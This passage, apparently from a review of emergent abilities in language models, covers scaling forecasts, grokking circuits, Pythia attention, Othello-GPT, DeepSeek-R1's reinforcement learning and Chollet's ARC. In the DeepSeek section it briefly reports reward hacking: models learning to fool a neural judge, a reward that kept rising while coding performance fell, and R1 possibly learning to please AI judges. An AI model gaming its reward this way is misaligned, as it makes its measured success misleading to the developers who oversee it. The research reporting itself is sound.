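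If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, a forecast that reaches four times ahead in compute gives about ten months' notice. That range would have been too short to forecast GPT-3's 80% from its 13-billion-parameter version, which used less than a thirteenth of the compute. An error of 0.1 in the loss also matters more for larger models. Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2, which almost always failed a difficult programming test at 70 billion parameters, would begin to improve at about 325 billion. The loss at those two sizes differs by only 0.15, and they could not check the forecast because Meta had trained no Llama 2 of the larger size. They also do not know why finetuning makes an ability appear earlier, and they expect it to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of AI agents.

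Multiple-choice tests pose a further problem because a forecast of the score has to cover the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) showed this with five families of models and twelve tests. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.5.

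The probability of the correct answer, considered alone, was fairly predictable. On one science test, its logarithm had a correlation of more than 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. This share fell to about 40% when the team rescaled the probabilities to count only the available options, and the relationship was weaker still for accuracy. Larger models also tended to give more probability to the wrong options, by amounts that varied enormously between questions, and this variation does not cancel out over a whole test. The Brier score, a smooth measure that three of the same researchers had used a year earlier to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, was also hard to forecast.

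### Which claims survive

The evidence supports only a weak form of the claim that abilities appear suddenly. GPT-3's jump in addition scores is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model, because answers were marked all-or-nothing and the model sizes were far apart. The bend that Du and colleagues found and the split between Zhao and colleagues' training runs are better evidence because both persist under continuous measures, but neither supports the idea that an ability switches on at a particular number of parameters.

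The claim that abilities emerge unpredictably is better supported, as a description of what forecasters can do in practice. Someone who looks only at scores that have stayed near zero cannot tell when they will rise, and the methods that improve on this give limited warning. These methods also all require a test of the ability, so they cannot forecast one that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI could have counted GPT-3's wrong digits because it already had a set of addition problems.

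## What changes inside a network when an ability appears

A test score can show when an ability appears, but not what changed in the network to produce it. In a few small networks, researchers have traced the change to particular parts. The most complete account is of a transformer that learned to add.

### Memorising first, generalising later

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on part of the table for operations like this one and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7.

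In the best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-out examples was still at chance. It barely improved on these until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking". The delay grew quickly as they removed training data. For one operation, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the delay by 40% to 50%. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network failed to generalise even when it trained on 95% of the table.

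### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. The single-layer network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 and began to answer the rest correctly after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For numbers a and b, the first step supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w is a fixed angle, a whole number of 113ths of a full turn. The attention and feed-forward steps then combine them using the angle-addition identities:

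$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Sums past 113 need no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

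On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. The number 8 becomes 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 7 becomes 210°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which corresponds to 90°, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, directly opposite, scores −1.

On a single circle with 113 positions, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions apart, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

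To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

### Gradual change beneath the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track how much of it was in place during training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it falls as the rotation method improves. The excluded loss is the network's loss on its training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memory.

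| Phase | Epochs | Change inside the network | Change in ordinary test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Excluded loss falls; the key frequencies play no part | None |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | None |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Sudden improvement |

The network had therefore built most of the method before its answers improved. Until then, what remained of the memorised solution had outweighed the right answer on unseen sums.

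Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent, seems to drive the change. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, by 0.1% at the settings used here, so a parameter that did nothing to lower the loss would halve in about 700 steps. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger parameters than five rotations do, so once both methods fit the training data, weight decay favours the rotations. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, without a delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, reports that a 2023 account of grokking as a competition between the two methods correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses the general method.

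These measures explain the jump but could not have forecast it. Nanda and colleagues had to find the finished algorithm before they could define the measures, and even then they could not predict when the test results would improve.

### Copying later attention into an earlier model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar changes in models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved 154 copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

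One task was to repeat a string. The prompt contained a string that ended in 9, followed by the same string without the 9, and a model counted as having learned the task once it made 9 the most probable next token. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the time varied widely between seeds. In the training run the paper plots, the probability of the 9 stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this rise, because probability is a continuous measure, but most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the rise may have taken several hundred steps. It differs from grokking, in which a model improves after it already fits its training data.

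Baherwani and colleagues then compared the last checkpoint before the jump with the first one after it. They ran the same prompt through both and replaced one head's attention weights in the earlier model with those from the same head in the later one, changing nothing else, not even the head's values. They tested every head this way, then made the replacement together in the 16 heads that had most raised the probability of the right answer. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already use the right information, but its attention heads were not attending to it.

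The test is somewhat biased toward finding a gain, because Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads using the same prompt on which they measured it. With other strings, the jump came at different times and involved partly different heads. In the largest models, the lists of heads for two strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance. Repetition therefore looks more like several related skills that share some heads than a single skill.

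Two of the heads had easily recognisable functions. One attended to the previous token, and the other attended to the token that the model should copy. Together they resemble the mechanism behind induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An induction head predicts that a sequence will continue as it did before. Suppose a text contains the word "attention", split into the tokens "atten" and "tion". A previous-token head records at "tion" that "atten" came before it. When "atten" appears again, the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to the earlier "tion" and makes "tion" the likely next token. This works even for words that the model has never seen, so it is a simple form of in-context learning. The ability might appear suddenly because neither head is much use without the other.

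### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks that have one. In one task, the input was 16 random bits, and each output bit recorded whether the number of 1s among three specific input bits was odd or even. The network had to learn which three bits mattered for each output.

Suppose an output bit depends on input bits 2, 7 and 11. A network that attends only to bits 2 and 7 does no better than chance, because bit 11 reverses the answer half the time. Gradient descent therefore has little to follow until the network happens to attend to all three. As a result, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned another output bit.

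The task was hardest when about half the bits mattered, which is also when there are the most possible combinations. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16, but only 560 ways to choose 3. With 32 input bits, networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention towards the right bits, a network learned the version with 8 bits out of 16 in under 1,000 steps, after making almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias. In a second task, the pattern was only three neighbouring cells, but networks still couldn't find it when the input was long enough. Real text probably poses a similar difficulty, since a model may have to pick out a few relevant tokens from thousands.

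Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head can learn a useful pattern independently, so a larger model has more chances of learning one early. That would explain why the larger Pythia models were faster on average but still unpredictable, although they also differed from the smaller ones in other ways. It also fits smooth scaling laws, because overall loss can fall steadily if a model acquires thousands of small skills at different times.

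### A board inside a move predictor

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board.

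After training on 20 million random Othello games, the network's top prediction for the next move in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any of the games that open with the move C5, a quarter of all possible games. This version's error rate was still only 0.02%.

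Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, against about 26% for a probe on an untrained network. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also altered the internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that later research found the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. With those labels, even a simple linear probe is over 99% accurate.

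Critics object that the network may have no unified model of the game, only a large collection of local rules. Singh and colleagues cite a neuron that responds when someone has just played A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A person would apply one rule about trapped lines to the whole board. Singh and colleagues could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well with short rules like this. The others seem to take part in more distributed computations.

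The training games also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) discusses a version trained on championship games, a much smaller and less varied collection. It can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both lead to the same board. If someone replaces a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produces become invalid. The version trained on random games does not have these faults, although the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% late in the game.

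*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) partly answers the objection. A linear probe uses 192 separate patterns, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, and these could be unrelated. Lee and colleagues built a probe that has to assemble the board from one code per square, one code per state and a shared way of combining them. This probe was 99% accurate with little more than half as many parameters, and its codes for the squares reflected the rows and columns of the board. Editing the network through this probe changed its predicted moves with almost no errors, even for several squares at once. Othello-GPT therefore seems to store the board in a single, organised format, though it may still use many local rules to work out what goes on each square.

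### Five criteria for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues, the complexity scientists who want evidence of internal reorganisation, list five conditions for emergence and use the term when at least some of them hold. They discuss Othello-GPT but not the other two experiments. On the evidence so far, the three cases compare as follows:

| Condition | What it requires | Modular addition | Repetition in Pythia | Othello-GPT |
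|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More components bring a new internal organisation | No | Partly | No |
| Criticality | A rapid change brings a new organisation | Partly | Yes | Not tested |
| Compression | The network uses a shorter internal description | Yes | Partly | Yes, for the board |
| Novel bases | The network finds new building blocks for its data | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| Generalisation | What it learned from one task works on different ones | No | Partly | No |

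Modular addition is the best example of compression, because five rotations replace a table of 12,769 answers. It only partly meets the criticality condition, because the test results changed suddenly but the method formed over 8,000 epochs. Pythia is the only case in which size clearly mattered. Larger models were more likely to develop the new organisation, but size wasn't essential, since some of the smallest models learned the same task. None of the three cases fully meets the last condition, because Krakauer and colleagues require success at a different kind of task, and unseen sums and games are new examples of a familiar one. Copying comes closest because it is useful in so many texts.

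Krakauer and colleagues considered Othello-GPT a possible case of compression but thought the evidence that it used its internal representation of the board was weak. Lee and colleagues' later edits weaken that doubt, at least for the version trained on random games.

They also distinguish two routes to emergence. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as a fluid, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains and language models, each part adapts to a complex environment. This distinction underlies their worry that training simply programs a network with what its data already contain. The addition network is still a strong case for emergence, because although a table of sums has a circular structure, nobody supplied the sines and cosines that the network used to represent it.

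### From small networks to large ones

Grokking may be a poor model for what happens in large language models, because it depends heavily on the set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the range of model sizes with consistent grokking narrowed as the modulus grew. For moduli 193, 197 and 199, no model size in the study showed delayed generalisation with all ten seeds. Language models also see most of their training text only about once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it before generalising.

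Something similar may happen in pretraining. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested grammar in models with 35 million to 130 million parameters. They compared test sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with sentences whose key phrase had not. For five of the six kinds of grammar that qualified for the test, the models reached 80% accuracy first on the sentences with familiar phrases. Dividing the sentences at random rarely produced as long a lag. But phrases that appear in the training text also tend to use words that are more common, which may have made them easier for the models.

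In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They found that test performance on a topic often improved well after the loss on related training text had levelled off, and that the timing varied by topic. Meanwhile, the model began to send similar texts through more similar sequences of experts, which suggests that it was using shared methods to process those texts. Muckatira and colleagues object that the test scores came from models with extra finetuning, so pretraining may not account for the whole delay.

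The Pythia result is more likely to carry over to larger models, because the Pythia models learned from ordinary text and larger models use the same kind of attention. But Baherwani and colleagues caution that they studied only elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. An ability such as writing a working program probably depends on many mechanisms, so copying 16 attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint might improve it very little.

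### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

A capability could meet all five conditions and still fall short of what Krakauer and colleagues call emergent intelligence. That requires doing "more with less" by adapting a few ideas to many problems, which they say a calculator does not do. Physicists, for example, use the inverse square law for gravity, electrostatics and sound. They also describe a gifted mathematician as good at analogies and often poor at arithmetic. A system that gains each new skill by adding machinery does "more with more".

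By this standard, the addition network is capable but not intelligent. There is no sign that it could adapt its elegant method to another problem. A person who understands clocks, by contrast, can quickly work out what day of the week it will be in 40 days. Induction heads do better because the same mechanism works on any repeated text, but copying is a very limited ability.

The best evidence here of something more flexible comes from a much larger model. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to name things from descriptions, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Its accuracy rose from about 75% with one worked example in the prompt to 88% with 24. In the middle layers, the model arranged the concepts in a structure that changed little in later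 layers and became more consistent between prompts with more examples. By altering this structure directly, Xu and colleagues showed that the model used it to choose its answers.

Krakauer and colleagues also argue that a sentence of instruction can reorganise a person's approach to a task within minutes, and that nobody has demonstrated the same in a language model. Llama came fairly close when it built its structure from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. But Xu and colleagues tested it on matching tasks, such as pairing words with descriptions and countries with capitals. They did not show that the model could rework an idea from one field to solve a problem in another.

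## DeepSeek-R1 and reasoning learned by reinforcement

During pretraining, a language model lowers its loss by matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the model for solving a problem by any method, so it could in principle find methods that nobody wrote down. The best-documented test of this idea is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025 and described again in *Nature* that September. OpenAI's o1 was the first model to show large-scale reasoning from reinforcement learning, according to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), but DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download the model.

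### A reward for the right answer

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually finetune a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they skipped this stage because human solutions might limit the methods the model tried.

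DeepSeek trained the model on questions that a program could mark. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check.

A short prompt told the model to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part. The training program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another, equally weighted, for using the markers. It compared mathematical answers with a reference answer and ran code against test cases, but it never judged the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as the judge because, during long training, a model can learn to produce answers that fool such a judge, a problem known as reward hacking.

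### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns these rewards into changes to the parameters. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The 16 answers differed because a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. GRPO then gives each answer an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

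$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the reward for formatting. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are:

$$\text{right: } \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

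The training program adjusts the parameters to make the four right answers more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +3.87, so GRPO reinforces rare successes strongly. But if all 16 were wrong or all 16 were right, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

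GRPO also limits how far a single batch of answers can change the model. It maximises:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D$$

ρ_i is the answer's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a right answer earns no further credit once it is 20% more probable than before. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. DeepSeek replaced the copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the whole run.

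Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This prediction is hard when the model may later correct a mistake. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so it needs no second network and uses less memory and computation.

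### Longer answers and self-checking

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question, accuracy reached 86.7%. The run used 512 chips for just over eight days. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the run's compute at 3.75% of what DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

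The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reward did not depend on length, so longer answers had presumably been right more often. But part of the growth came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped.

Guo and colleagues present the model's self-checking as emergent. Partway through one algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start. According to the preprint, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. But DeepSeek raised the length limit at about the same time, which may explain some of the spikes. The answers also grew much longer, so the words may not have become more common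 relative to the rest of the text.

Nobody had rewarded self-checking directly, but some base models already did it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found reflective passages in base models' answers to the hardest AIME questions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites two other studies that found base models backtracking and verifying their work. DeepSeek's own base model could have learned to do this from its pretraining data, which, according to the company's preprint, contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. Self-checking fits the loosest sense of emergence, but it probably emerged in pretraining, and reinforcement learning then made it more common.

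### Many attempts at the same problem

The rise in R1-Zero's AIME score raises a similar issue. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable at problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

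$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
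| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. They compared base models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems while pass@256 fell.

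Lucky guesses could account for some of the base model's correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the model's rare successes. They could judge six of the hardest AIME questions it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of them. Guessing also cannot explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

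The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, including GRPO, and all of them left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. In contrast, a model distilled from R1, meaning it was trained on R1's worked solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for current reinforcement learning, but they leave open whether much longer training could exceed it.

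### Longer and broader training

ProRL, a 2025 study, offered evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new solution strategies. Khatri and colleagues report that its team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and that the model found strategies beyond those of its base model.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts on each test problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved, training raised its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems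 moved pass@1024 on a programming test in opposite directions from the base model's score.

The effect of reinforcement learning can also depend on when it begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to a model saved during pretraining, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. When finetuning came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

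Other recent results are closer to those of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although the paper also found that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is one problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence by itself.

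Cheng and colleagues also compared the Qwen model's methods before and after training. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from all 16 of the base model's answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range.

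A base model may occasionally use a method that does not appear in 16 of its answers. If it used a method 5% of the time, it would have a 44% chance of not using it in 16 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) has a similar problem. It credits training with new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong. A model with a 10% success rate would get all eight wrong 43% of the time. The test therefore tends to overstate new knowledge, yet the paper concludes that reinforcement learning rarely adds any. It attributes most gains to greater reliability and to finishing within the length limit.

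The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no solution is impossible for the base model. If training raised a success rate from one in a million to 10%, most users would call that a new ability, although the probabilities had only shifted. GRPO has difficulty getting started when successes are this rare. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing a right one. At one in a million, a group will almost never contain one, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can get past this limit by giving the model some structure before the rewards become informative. For example, practice on easier problems could make a first success on harder ones more likely.

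Greater reliability can also let a model complete longer tasks, much as small gains in accuracy per digit can produce a jump in addition scores. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 50% of the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, but at 90% per step it succeeds about 35% of the time. A model could become able to do the longer task this way without learning any new step.

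The evidence fits a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Short training on mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, though it often loses some rare ones. Broader training, or training on tasks where the base model seldom succeeds, can let a model solve more problems within a realistic number of attempts. Nobody has published a comparable test of the largest systems.

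### Predicting the gains from more training

Developers have spent far more on reinforcement learning since R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for it in o3 as in o1, and that xAI made a similar leap between Grok 3 and Grok 4. To find out whether such investments pay off predictably, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its success on 1,000 others that they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

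$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the average success rate after an amount of compute C, R_0 is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, twice C_mid gives 80% of the possible gain, and four times C_mid gives 94%.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. A curve they fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

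The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In an early version, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised it, though they slowed progress at first, and some methods that led early in training fell behind later. The starting model mattered even more: Scout surpassed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so pretraining a better model can help more than extending reinforcement learning.

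A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve can level off even if a model could still learn more from reinforcement learning. The forecasts also apply to new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of similar curves varied with the training data and the subject of the test. Khatri and colleagues got good forecasts for mathematics and programming together, but both subjects have answers that a program can check.

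### Tasks without checkable answers

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it was hard to read, occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and did less well at writing. DeepSeek built R1 to correct this, starting again from the base model and adding several stages of training. Guo and colleagues report these scores along the way:

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
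|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable questions | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Finetuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Finetuning on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them not about reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

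In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers to general requests with another model's. Reinforcement learning on reasoning (Dev1 to Dev2) added 15 points on AIME but fewer than 6 on AlpacaEval. The largest gain on AlpacaEval came in the last stage, when DeepSeek also rewarded answers that a separate network rated as helpful. That network had learned from another AI model's preferences, so R1 may partly have learned to write answers that AI judges prefer. But people liked its answers too. In January 2025, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from unnamed models.

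DeepSeek used the helpfulness reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using it for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems and found that their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects, which gives little reason to expect automatic gains outside mathematics. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the strategies that worked in training and carries them over to questions the model treats as similar. This improves results on tasks that need those strategies but worsens them on tasks that need others. Finetuning on worked solutions usually caused broader losses, because it strengthens only the strategies in the examples, while reinforcement learning strengthens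 any that lead to a right answer.

*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reported that researchers were trying to extend R1's methods beyond mathematics and code. The main obstacle is the reward. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* (Science News) notes that people's preferences about text are subjective, while the result of a sum or a program can be checked. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a program can mark reliably, however hard it is for humans. They consider scaling up pure reinforcement learning an open problem for complex tasks that lack such a check.

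## ARC-AGI and the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks

R1-Zero became good at competition mathematics by practising on thousands of mathematics questions. Its score shows how skilled it became, but not how well it would handle a kind of problem it had never seen. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet used this difference to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. To measure this, he introduced a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

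### Skill that data can buy

AI researchers have usually compared machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Chollet objects that skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system as skilled as they like, but its skill then doesn't show how well it generalises. Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. The first program learned far more from each game, so by Chollet's definition it is more intelligent.

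The full definition uses algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has already seen. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has seen since. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measures only the reward an agent earns, regardless of how much knowledge its designers built in. One objection to *On the Measure of Intelligence* is that it covers only part of the subject. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces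 to it.

### Grid puzzles

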